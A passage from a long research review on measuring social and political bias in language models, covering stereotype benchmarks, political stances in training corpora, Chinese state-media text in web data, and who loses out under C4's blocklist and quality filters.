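Scores for separate characteristics show that 50% is a poor definition of "unbiased". The table gives the CrowS-Pairs scores of OLMo 2 1B.

| Characteristic | Pairs | Untrained | Step 130,000 | End of pretraining | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 320 | 56.9% | 63.4% | 64.7% | 65.6% |
| Race or colour | 508 | 52.6% | 58.5% | 59.4% | 56.3% |
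| Religion | 111 | 20.7% | 43.2% | 43.2% | 44.1% |
| Socioeconomic status | 190 | 47.4% | 63.2% | 71.1% | 70.5% |
| All pairs | 1,677 | 46.1% | 58.1% | 59.7% | 59.7% |

An untrained model, whose parameters are random, preferred the stereotypical sentence in only 20.7% of the religion pairs, probably because of how the pairs are worded. Such a model gives every token roughly the same probability, so once its scores are divided by length, it tends to prefer the sentence with more letters per token. A sentence can therefore score lower simply because the group it mentions has a short name.

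The trained model's score of 43% for religion therefore looks slightly anti-stereotypical, although training raised it by more than 22 points. The gender score was already almost 7 points above 50% before training. Changes during training are more informative than the distance from 50%, but they also depend partly on the untrained model's score.

Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) criticised such tests for a different reason. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, they found only a limited correlation between the CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet scores of the models they examined. Yahia and colleagues' results show a similar disagreement. Ten versions of Pythia with 410 million parameters averaged 51.3% on CrowS-Pairs, which suggests almost no bias, but 58.3% on StereoSet.

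A second criticism is that a model that prefers stereotypical sentences doesn't necessarily treat people unfairly. Trhlik and colleagues cite earlier work by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues and by Cao and colleagues, who found that scores of this kind correlate only weakly with bias in practical tasks. A model could prefer many stereotypical sentences and still rank job applicants fairly, or the reverse.

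Bias in small models is also hard to measure by asking them questions. Yahia and colleagues tried BBQ, a multiple-choice test that includes questions without enough information to answer. For example, it might describe a conversation between a janitor and a scientist, then ask which one failed classes at school. The smaller OLMo 2 models strongly preferred particular answer letters, whatever the question. The test spreads stereotypical answers evenly over the three letters, so this preference produces a bias score close to zero even in a model that prefers stereotypes elsewhere.

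### Random seeds and different corpora

Two models trained on the same text can show different stereotypes, because the random seed determines their initial parameters and the order of the training text. Yahia and colleagues compared ten seeds of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model and found that the overall CrowS-Pairs score ranged from 48.8% to 52.8%. The range for physical appearance was 19.4 points, but that category has only 72 sentence pairs, so the difference amounts to 14 pairs.

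They also compared 25 models with about 1 billion parameters and the same architecture, each trained on 100 billion tokens but from different corpora. These are data interventions, although some of the corpora differ in many respects at once.

| Change to the corpus | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma, with Reddit removed | 56.2% to 56.3% | 61.0% to 60.4% |
| Falcon and Common Crawl text, best-rated 10% | 56.1% to 59.8% | 61.7% to 63.7% |
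| DCLM, best-rated 10% | 59.2% to 57.3% | 61.9% to 62.9% |
| DCLM, 3% rated most educational | 59.2% to 52.0% | 61.9% to 60.0% |

Removing Reddit hardly changed the model's overall scores. The gender scores moved closer to 50% on both tests, but the race scores moved in opposite directions on the two tests, so there was no clear effect on racial stereotypes.

Quality filters had equally inconsistent effects. Keeping the 10% of documents that one classifier rated highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score for one corpus and lowered it for another. A mixture of 75% DCLM and 25% Dolma scored 63.5% on StereoSet, higher than either corpus alone.

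Many of these differences could be chance. Each score has a margin of error of about 2 points, and each corpus had only one model. Among the ten Pythia seeds, the standard deviation on CrowS-Pairs was 1.2 points, so two models trained on identical text could easily differ by 3 points. This is only a rough guide because the seeds came from smaller models, but most of the changes in the table are no larger than that.

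The main exception is the strictest educational filter, which lowered the CrowS-Pairs score by about 7 points, far more than the variation between random seeds. It lowered the StereoSet score by only 2 points, which is within the margin of error. Educational text may contain fewer stereotypes about the groups in CrowS-Pairs, but the filter also changes the subjects, style and vocabulary of the corpus, and any of these could affect the score.

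### Why post-training changes stories more than scores

The results on post-training seem to conflict. Post-training greatly increased the number of women in text generated by OLMo 7B, but it left OLMo 2 1B's overall CrowS-Pairs score at 59.7%.

Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, offer evidence that helps explain this. They asked four successive versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for short stories about people in 15 occupations, without stating the person's gender. A classifier then labeled each story as being about a man or a woman. When tested on other stories, whose prompts did state the gender, the classifier was correct about 90% of the time.

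Every stage of post-training made female characters more likely, but the differences between occupations persisted. Compared with the base model, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after training on example conversations, 2.77 times as high after preference training and 3.14 times as high after training with rewards.

A general shift towards women can leave stereotypes in place. Suppose a base model makes 80% of nurses and 10% of mechanics female. The odds of being female are 4 to 1 for nurses and 1 to 9 for mechanics. Multiplying both odds by 3.14 gives about 93% for nurses and 26% for mechanics. The average female share rises from 45% to 59%, but the model still makes most nurses female and most mechanics male.

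A sentence test would miss this change because the model prefers "she" for the nurse and "he" for the mechanic both before and after post-training. The preferred pronoun would change only for occupations near an even split. Some of those changes would cancel out, because a shift towards "she" strengthens stereotypes about women's jobs and weakens those about men's jobs.

How the models were tested also matters. A request for a story can bring out patterns that a model learned in post-training, whereas CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet only measure the probabilities of isolated sentences. The story and sentence studies also used different OLMo models, so measuring both in the same model would be a better test of this explanation.

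Yahia and colleagues found further evidence inside the models that the old associations survive post-training. They added random noise to the model's representation of a word such as "Italy", which weakened its preference for the stereotype. They then restored the original values at one position and layer at a time to see where this brought the preference back. The positions and layers that mattered were nearly the same before and after post-training. Values copied from the base model also restored the preference in the post-trained model, and vice versa. The strength of the preferences changed modestly and in no consistent direction. For professions, it rose by 14% in OLMo 2 and 10% in Qwen2.5 but fell by 9% in Llama 3.2.

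The source of the new preference for female characters is less clear. Gadhia and colleagues searched the 2.1 million example conversations and found only 7.7% more female words than male ones. For most of the 15 occupations, the people mentioned were mainly men. The researchers conclude that the surplus of female words is too small to explain the shift.

That conclusion is right for a simple count, but the count includes every kind of conversation. Requests for a story about an invented person may be a small and unusual part of the data, with a much higher share of women. Seshadri and colleagues found the same problem with image captions. Solving it here would similarly require comparing the stories with the training examples that most resemble the prompts.

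The Olmo 3 base model already gave nearly all of 84 occupations a higher female share than US labour statistics do, whereas the first OLMo under-represented women in most occupations. The prompts and the training text both differed. Language models wrote or rewrote much of Olmo 3's midtraining text, so the base model may have picked up a preference for female characters from older chatbots. This is a guess, because Gadhia and colleagues traced only the example conversations.

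Their results also show why counting men and women isn't enough. When the prompt stated the person's gender, post-training made the stories about men clearly more varied in content. For stories about women, the increase was smaller after training on example conversations and not significant after the later stages. A model could therefore write about women more often, but with less variety than when it writes about men.

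### Training on altered text

Trhlik and colleagues tested directly whether changing the training text changes a model's stereotypes. Retraining BERT, a language model from 2018, takes more than 500 hours on a graphics processor, so they used a smaller-scale substitute that trains in about 30 hours on 100 million words of children's books, subtitles, Wikipedia and similar text. In that text, male words are twice as common as female ones.

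Before relying on the substitute, they applied existing methods for reducing bias to both models. Bias and language ability changed very similarly in the two models, with a correlation of 0.98. They then altered the corpus and trained new models from scratch, measuring bias as the average of the CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet scores.

In the first experiment, they added a copy of every sentence that contained a gendered word, with the genders swapped. For example, a sentence about a male mechanic would be copied as one about a female mechanic. The corpus grew by 59%, and the trained model had a clearly lower bias score. As a control, they trained a model on a corpus with the same number of randomly duplicated sentences. Its language ability suffered to a similar degree, but its bias score fell only slightly, so the benefit came mainly from balancing the genders. Repeating the gender-swapping experiment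 with four random seeds gave consistent results.

When the researchers changed which words appeared together, the model's preferences changed too. This is causal evidence, which the correlation with PMI cannot provide. The result may not hold for large chatbots, because these small models are trained to fill in missing words rather than predict the next one, and on far less text.

Another method used a language model to rewrite sentences, randomly changing references to gender and race. It reduced the bias score more than gender-swapping did and slightly improved language ability. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the rewritten sentences were more varied and covered more characteristics.

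Trhlik and colleagues also deleted sentences that classifiers had marked as toxic or hateful, about 3.4% of the corpus. C4's makers had instead deleted whole pages that contained a blocked word. Deleting the toxic sentences significantly reduced the bias score. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences did not reduce it as much, so the effect was not simply due to having less text.

Rewriting the toxic sentences worked less well than deleting them. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 made the sentences polite while keeping their meaning, but the bias score fell only a little. Trhlik and colleagues suspect that the rewriting introduced Llama's own biases. The polite sentences may also have kept the original stereotypes. For example, removing the insult from a sentence about women drivers might leave the claim that they drive badly.

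## Political stances in training text and in model answers

Large commercial chatbots tend to give left-leaning answers to political questions, and their training text is an obvious possible cause. Researchers can't identify political stances by counting words, so they mostly have language models label samples of the text.

### Left- and right-leaning documents

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues made the broadest count of political stances in training text for *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025, revised 2026). They sampled English documents, excluding code and mathematics, from four Olmo 3 datasets and from the pretraining corpora of two other open models: RefinedWeb, a filtered web corpus used for Falcon2 11B, and the Pile, used for Pythia 12B. Two language models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

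| Dataset | Documents | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 pretraining | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Olmo 3 midtraining | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3 example conversations | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Olmo 3 preference data | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

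On average, 5.4% of the pretraining and midtraining documents had a political leaning, compared with 2.5% of the post-training documents. The political text in the post-training data is more lopsided, however. Common keywords in the example conversations include "harmful", "stereotypes" and "respectful", so some of the documents labelled left-leaning may show a chatbot declining to write something offensive rather than making a political argument.

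Ceron and colleagues tested the labelling models on 2,923 American news articles that people had already labelled. The two models together found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, and labelled most of the rest neutral. If they missed documents in the corpora at the same rates, the true left-to-right ratio for Olmo 3's pretraining text would be about 2.25 instead of 1.77. One possible reason for the gap in detection rates is that the models lean left and label some left-wing positions neutral.

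False alarms matter more for the overall shares. The models assigned a political leaning to 14% of the neutral news articles. Their false-alarm rate on ordinary web pages must be much lower, because they flagged only about 6% of Olmo 3's pretraining documents. But that rate is unknown, because a second test, on documents from Dolma, included no neutral ones. The 5.4% figure is therefore only a rough estimate.

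Ceron and colleagues also looked at where documents came from, using a list of 94 popular American news outlets. They counted an outlet as left-leaning if people had labelled more of its articles left than right. Left-leaning outlets supplied 86% of the matching documents in RefinedWeb, 85% in Olmo 3's pretraining text and 80% in its midtraining text. This agrees with the classifier, but the list contains 74 left-leaning outlets and 20 right-leaning ones, so the left-leaning share would be 79% even if every outlet had supplied the same number of documents. The check is also not fully independent of the classifier, because it covers only documents that the classifier had marked as left or right.

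### Stance scores

"Left" and "right" cover many separate opinions, so Ceron and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.4 mini, label whether documents supported or opposed eight kinds of policy. They gave each corpus a stance score for each policy:

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

The score is (S − O)/(S + O), where S is the number of documents that support a policy and O is the number that oppose it. It ranges from −1, when every document with a stance opposes the policy, to 1, when every one supports it. In RefinedWeb, 658 documents supported more social welfare and 310 opposed it, so the score is 348/968, or 0.36. The table gives scores for two corpora, calculated from the published counts.

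| Policy | Supporting, RefinedWeb | Opposing, RefinedWeb | Stance, RefinedWeb | Stance, the Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More social welfare | 658 | 310 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Open foreign policy | 475 | 307 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| More environmental protection | 839 | 217 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Liberal society | 2,044 | 641 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Law and order | 705 | 919 | −0.13 | −0.16 |
| Free-market economics | 397 | 1,153 | −0.49 | −0.47 |
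| Restrained public spending | 287 | 689 | −0.41 | −0.47 |
| Restrictive migration policy | 234 | 280 | −0.09 | −0.07 |

To measure the models' own stances, Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from websites that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. One is a proposal for free childcare for all parents on at least three days a week. They worded each statement in six ways, including a negated version and one with the opposite meaning, which help expose a model that agrees with everything. They combined the six wordings with 12 sets of instructions and drew 30 answers to each of the 72 resulting prompts, or 2,160 answers per statement.

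A model's stance on a policy is the average of a × r over the relevant statements. The value of r runs from −1 (always disagrees) to 1 (always agrees), and a is 1 if agreeing with the statement means supporting the policy and −1 if it means opposing it. For example, if a model agreed with free childcare in 80% of its answers and disagreed in 20%, r would be 0.6. Since a is 1 for this statement, it would add 0.6 to the total for social welfare before averaging. A score near zero can mean that the model has no consistent view, because its answers change with the wording.

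Ceron and colleagues then correlated each model's eight scores with those of its training data. The average correlation was 0.88. It was 0.92 for the Olmo 3 base model and its pretraining text, 0.96 for Olmo 3 after training on example conversations, and 0.88 for Falcon2. Pythia's correlation was 0.66, which was not statistically significant (confidence interval −0.09 to 0.93). Many of Pythia's answers were unusable.

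### Whose corpus does a model match?

The correlation of 0.88 is limited evidence that models copy the politics of their training text, because it is based on only eight points per model, and five of the seven comparisons involve versions of Olmo 3.

The way the policies are worded also makes a high correlation likely. Supporting the first four policies in the table is a left-wing position, and supporting the last four is a right-wing one. Two sources that both lean left will therefore tend to have positive scores for the first four and negative scores for the others. An imaginary model that took the left-wing side of all eight issues with equal strength would have a correlation of 0.91 with RefinedWeb, slightly higher than that of Falcon2, which was trained on it. The result shows that models and corpora lean the same way overall, but it is weak evidence about whether a model's stances vary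 with its training text from one issue to the next.

The correlation also can't show that a model follows its own corpus in particular, because the four pretraining and midtraining corpora correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, and RefinedWeb and the Pile at 0.997. Falcon2's answers would therefore fit the Pile about as well as they fit RefinedWeb. Ceron and colleagues chose models with little overlap in their training data so that shared documents could not explain the results, but the corpora were politically very similar even though they were collected separately from the web. They acknowledge that their correlations don't establish cause.

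*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S et al., 2025) also compared models with people. It used 32 US Supreme Court cases for which a survey had asked the public whether they agreed with the ruling. One case concerned limits on religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic. About 54% of respondents agreed with the Court that states could not ban the gatherings. Agreement was 77% among Republicans and 29% among Democrats.

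For each case, Xu and colleagues used keywords to find relevant documents in five corpora. Llama 3 70B rated each document from 1 (strongly against the ruling) to 5 (strongly in favour). The researchers averaged these ratings and compared them with eight models' answers to the survey questions, using 30 answers per case. The answers from two chat versions of OLMo correlated with the ratings for Dolma, their pretraining corpus, at 0.57 and 0.63. Neither version's answers correlated significantly with public opinion.

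Xu and colleagues compared correlations using the Williams test, which is designed for correlations that share the same model's answers. An ordinary test would be misleading because a few unusual answers can affect both correlations. OLMo's and GPT-4o's answers correlated significantly more strongly with Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR than with the survey respondents. For Llama 3 70B, the correlation was 0.53 with RedPajama and 0.48 with Democrats, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

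People who write online about the death penalty or voting rights are not a random sample of the public, so it makes sense that models trained on their text would resemble them more than the public. But this study can't tie a model to its own corpus either. Most of the models correlated with Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR, whichever of these they had trained on, and GPT-4o's training text is not public. BLOOMZ, which trained partly on text from OSCAR, matched none of the three. The documents were also rated by a language model, Llama, and the correlations will be too high if it tends to read ambiguous articles as supporting the side that models usually take. Its ratings of 80 documents correlated with human ratings at 0.68, which leaves room for such errors.

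### Training on partisan text

Experiments that alter training data give clearer evidence that political text can change a model's answers. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) further trained two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six corpora of similar size, each containing left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news sites or Reddit. Each resulting model responded to the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, which gives an economic and a social score between −10 and 10. Higher economic scores are further right, and higher social scores are more conservative.

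Training generally moved the models toward the political leaning of the text, whether left or right. The largest change was in RoBERTa's social score, which fell from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news text by 0.64. Training for longer or on more partisan text did not push the scores towards the extremes.

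Feng and colleagues also split the corpora at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. In most cases, the later text moved models further from the centre than the earlier text did. This fits the view that American political writing became more polarised, although the topics changed as well.

The training also affected tasks that are not openly political. Feng and colleagues turned the partisan versions of RoBERTa into hate-speech detectors. The version trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9 out of 100 on hate speech against Black people, compared with 88.0 for the one trained on right-leaning Reddit posts. For hate speech against white people, the scores were 86.2 and 86.9. These gaps are small, but they would be hard to see in average accuracy because they partly cancel out.

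In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) had conversational models debate simulated users and recorded how often the models accepted the users' arguments. The models accepted arguments from left-leaning users more often, even when left- and right-leaning users defended the same position. For example, both users might oppose a tax increase, the left-leaning one because it burdens workers and the right-leaning one because it expands the state.

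Elbouanani and colleagues then fine-tuned models on 52,304 articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model Grok. Both sets of articles covered the same topics. Depending on the text, fine-tuning could largely erase the preference for left-leaning users or reverse it. People wrote most of Wikipedia, so the two encyclopedias differ in style as well as politics, and the political content may not explain the whole change.

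Both experiments added political text at the end of training, when it may have more influence than the same text would have during pretraining.

### State media in Chinese training text

Researchers who study state media can start from text whose source they know. For *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected about 531,000 Chinese newspaper articles based on government scripts and 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political ideas of Xi Jinping. They then searched for this text in the about 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus made from Common Crawl.

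To detect copying, they compared the runs of five words in each pair of documents using cosine similarity. If no run occurs twice in the same document, this is

similarity = shared runs / √(runs in document 1 × runs in document 2)

A scripted article with 400 runs and a web page with 900 might share 150 runs. Their similarity would be 150 divided by 600 (the square root of 400 × 900), or 0.25. Waight and colleagues counted a similarity of 0.2 or higher as a match. They set the threshold this low because a web page that copies an article usually also contains adverts and other text.

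There were 3.1 million matching documents, which is 1.64% of the Chinese documents and about 41 times the number from the Chinese Wikipedia site. Among documents that mention Chinese leaders or political institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would still include most of the copied text.

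State media can make up a larger share of web text in languages with less material online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which describes a collection of 118 million state-media articles, reports a share as high as 17.8% in Uyghur.

The training data of commercial chatbots is secret, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the models could complete 20-word phrases typical of Chinese state media. Given the first ten words, the models reproduced the rest almost exactly for 3% to 10% of the phrases. The models probably trained on text containing these phrases, though not necessarily on the original articles.

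To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2 13B, whose original corpus contained very little Chinese. They trained separate versions on scripted news, on other state-controlled news about similar topics, and on ordinary CulturaX pages. They then gave every version the same training on example conversations in English. They used GPT-4o to compare the versions' answers to 144 questions about China with those of a model trained without the extra Chinese text.

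After the new model was trained on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had a similar but weaker effect. This comparison matters because any Chinese text might make a model more positive about China. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called it a democracy, while the version trained on the same number of ordinary pages called it an autocracy.

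The effect was strongest for questions in Chinese and carried over most to Japanese and other text that shares many tokens with simplified Chinese. If commercial models had learned from the same kind of material, they should also answer more favourably in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers without knowing which language the question had been in. They chose the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for other questions.

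Waight and colleagues found a similar pattern in 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourably models tended to describe its government in that language compared with English. Most of these audits used models from 2023 and 2024, but the difference between Chinese and English persisted when the team repeated the test with models from 2026.

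The audits are weaker evidence than the training experiment, because languages differ in more than their state media. For example, censorship removes criticism of the government from the web, which could make a model's answers more favourable even if it had never trained on a scripted article. The experiment does show cause and effect, but its model trained only on scripted news during the last stretch of pretraining, whereas such text makes up about one document in 61 in Chinese CulturaX.

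Waight and colleagues believe that this influence has so far been unintended. Governments publish large amounts of free text to persuade people, while many independent newspapers charge for access or try to keep AI companies from using their articles. But any government, company or campaign group could publish text specifically to influence future models. Waight and colleagues expect the influence to be greatest in languages where an institution produces much of the text and little else is online. It is unclear how well such attempts would work on a leading chatbot, because developers filter their training text and can change a model's answers in post-training.

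### Before and after post-training

Researchers disagree about how much of a chatbot's political leaning comes from pretraining. Ceron and colleagues found that the Olmo 3 base model already leaned the same way as the later versions on most issues, and that post-training mainly made its answers more consistent. They concluded that pretraining had largely established the match between the political stances in the training data and those in the model's answers.

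*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared base and post-trained versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 using questions from a large American election survey. It attributes the models' partisan pattern mainly to post-training, which either introduced the pattern or made it much stronger.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, reached a similar conclusion about attitudes to countries. They gave seven pairs of base and chat models short descriptions of international incidents, such as one country shooting down another's military aircraft. They asked which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably, and kept only the scenarios where most models answered both questions consistently. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was roughly neutral towards China, while the chat version favoured it at odds of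 about 18 to 1.

In six of the seven families, post-training moved the model in the direction one might expect from the developer's home region. The three Western models became less favourable to China, and three of the four Chinese models became more favourable. However, only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China, and a result of six out of seven could be due to chance. Changing the language from English to Chinese made five of the chat models more favourable to China and two less favourable, a weaker pattern than Waight and colleagues found in larger commercial models.

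Base models are bad at answering survey questions, so a neutral result in any of these studies can mean either that the model learned no preference or that the question failed to bring one out. Bladon and Bent accept that they can't rule out the second explanation. Ceron and colleagues' result may therefore differ from the others partly because they used 2,160 answers per statement, which can reveal a weak tendency in inconsistent answers.

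Post-training may also hide a leaning that the model still has. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) describes an experiment that pushed a base model and its post-trained version in the same partisan direction by changing their internal numerical values. The base model then wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege", while the post-trained version kept giving balanced answers on the topic. The internal partisan score moved by the same amount in both models, but this follows from how the score is calculated, so it is weak evidence that the partisan associations survived post-training. The difference in the text is more informative, because it shows that post-training can stop an internal change from affecting the model's answers.

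*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a model's region of origin influences its training text, the languages it supports and the rules for moderating its answers. Comparing finished chatbots can't separate these influences. Waight and colleagues' experiment with Llama 2 comes closer to isolating the effect of training text, because the versions differed only in the added Chinese text and then received identical post-training. The political differences remained, but the post-training used general English instructions. Training specifically for balanced answers about China might have removed them.

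## What filters remove, and whose text is lost

Developers usually discard most of the text they collect, and counting the words in the finished corpus can't show what they removed. C4 is the best-studied example because its developers published their filtering rules and other researchers later rebuilt the corpus with and without some of those rules. The rules kept 156 billion of about 1.4 trillion tokens of English web text.

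### The rules behind C4

Google built C4 from a single snapshot of Common Crawl, taken in April 2019. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) gives the rules in this order:

1. Keep only lines that end in a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or closing quotation mark.
2. Discard pages with fewer than five sentences and lines with fewer than three words.
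3. Discard every page that contains any word on a public blocklist of "bad words".
4. Delete lines containing the word "Javascript", because many pages warn visitors to switch it on.
5. Discard pages with the placeholder text "lorem ipsum".
6. Discard pages with a curly bracket, which is common in computer code and rare in prose.
7. Keep one copy of any run of three sentences that occurs more than once.
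8. Discard pages unless a language detector gives at least a 99% probability that they are in English.

Most of these rules target menus, error messages and other text that nobody would want a model to imitate. Google's *Exploring Transfer Learning with T5* (2020) reports that the filtering as a whole improved results on later tasks. This doesn't show that the blocklist itself helped.

The blocklist came from the picture agency Shutterstock. According to *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024), it has 403 words, and Shutterstock used it to keep unwanted terms out of search suggestions. Filtering suggestions is much easier than judging web pages, because a site loses little by never suggesting the word "sex". A corpus that drops every page containing that word also loses health advice and court reports.

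### What the blocklist removed

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The blocklist removed 30 million of 395 million documents, or 7.6%, but 21% of the tokens, because the removed documents tended to be longer. They averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the remaining ones.

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Of the other clusters, some concerned medicine, law, politics, religion or infant care, and some contained hate speech.

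They also calculated the PMI between removal and each of 22 terms for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. Words for sexual orientations, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", scored highest. They did not publish removal rates for these terms, but a PMI of 1 (in base 2) would mean that documents with the term were removed twice as often as average, or about 15% of the time.

When they read samples of 50 removed documents, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the pages in these samples were therefore the kind of text the list was meant to catch. With so few documents, either figure could easily be off by 10 percentage points.

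Dodge and colleagues used a classifier to assign each document to its most likely dialect of English. The classifier was trained on 60 million tweets matched by location to US census data on race and ethnicity.

| Variety of English | Removed by the blocklist | Share of the finished C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
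| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

The classifier behind these widely quoted removal rates is unreliable on web pages. For *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), three native speakers of African American English read 1,054 of the C4 texts that the classifier had picked out. They found features of the dialect in only 45% of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability of 50% to 60%, and in 23% of those above 90%. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms or names of artists such as Lil Wayne. The 42% figure therefore partly measures the removal of pages about hip-hop.

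Even the texts that contained dialect features were often poor evidence of how people speak. The readers thought 51% of such texts in C4 were unlikely to have been written by native speakers. Most of these seemed to be machine-made, and others came from companies imitating the dialect in their marketing. The blocklist reduced the share of texts that the readers considered stereotypical or unsuitable for a model to write. However, the readers agreed about stereotypes no more than chance would predict, so how much the blocklist helped is uncertain.

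Even without the blocklist, the classifier would have labeled only 0.11% of the text as African American English, instead of 0.07%, so most of the shortage has other causes. Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters, since transcripts of everyday conversation are rare online.

They also tested 16 newer filters that use models instead of word lists. On web text from the RedPajama-v2 corpus, 13 of them were more likely to remove African American English than white mainstream English. They chose the texts for this test with the same classifier, using a probability cutoff of 80%, so some filters may have been rejecting lists of search terms rather than the dialect.

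### How a quality classifier works

A quality classifier learns to tell a reference collection, such as Wikipedia, from random web pages. One common type gives each word a weight and calculates

score = σ(b + Σ cᵢwᵢ)

where cᵢ is the number of times word i appears on the page, wᵢ is its weight, b is a constant and σ, as before, keeps the result between 0 and 1. Suppose that b is 0 and that training has given "university" a weight of 0.8, "film" 0.4 and "discount" −0.9. A page with one "university" and one "film" scores σ(1.2), or 0.77. If "discount" replaces "university", the score falls to σ(−0.5), or 0.38. The classifier never checks whether either page is accurate or well written. It rewards a page for sharing vocabulary with the reference collection, and therefore often for sharing its subjects.

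In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) measured whose writing this favours. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, extracted the creators' interests, occupations and locations from that page, and ran ten filters on another page from the same site. In one test they removed the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, and in another they kept only the highest-scoring 10%. A filter that treated all groups alike would remove or keep about 10% of each group's pages. The table shows two of the most favoured and two of the most penalised occupations or roles for four classifiers.

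| Reference collection | Most often kept | Most often removed |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit, as for GPT-3 | correspondent 38%, game developer 37% | home inspector 33%, realtor 24% |
| Pages linked from Reddit, as for the Pile | game developer 43%, game designer 39% | home inspector 31%, residential specialist 27% |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia, as for LLaMA | correspondent 32%, mayor 30% | quilter 25%, home inspector 24% |
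| Wikipedia alone | laureate 35%, soprano 33% | wedding planner 21%, home inspector 20% |

Pages by people in less prestigious occupations tended to score lower, though the relationship was weak. Nearly every filter scored individuals' pages higher than organisations' pages, even on the same topic. Lucy and colleagues had expected the reverse because organisations can pay for editing, but company pages tend to be shorter and more repetitive.

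Region mattered most for the filters that detect English. CLD2, a detector the Pile's makers used, was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages linked to Eastern Asia as pages linked to Northern Europe. Some of these pages mixed English with another language, and on others the detector mistook names of people, products and places for foreign text. Asian pages still scored lowest after Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic and length. The loss is probably larger than they measured, because their collection included only pages that another detector had accepted as English.

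A country's wealth did not predict how its pages scored. However, Lucy and colleagues cite an earlier study of US school newspapers in which GPT-3's quality filter gave higher scores to those from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas.

### Women and men in filtered text

Filters affect whom a corpus mentions as well as whose writing it includes. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) applied seven filters to text from an August 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl. They matched names in the text to a database of 10.8 million people and grouped those people by gender and origin. "Post-colonial" is their term for people from formerly colonised countries and for minorities such as African Americans. The table shows the share of mentions that five of the filters removed.

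| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase, a list of hateful terms | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Dolma's hate-speech classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Quality, compared with Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality, compared with pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

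Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters against harmful text systematically make women less visible. The direction is consistent, but the effect they measured on the corpus is small. Women received 21.5% of the mentions before filtering and 21.2% after C4's blocklist. The Reddit-based quality filter raised women's share to 24.7%. Part of the blocklist's effect was intended, since the occupation most often removed among Western women was pornographic actor.

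These figures may understate what happened in C4, because Stranisci and Hardmeier removed only the sentences that contained a listed word, while C4's makers removed the whole page. The test also covers only people famous enough to be in the database, so it can't show what happens to text about women in general.

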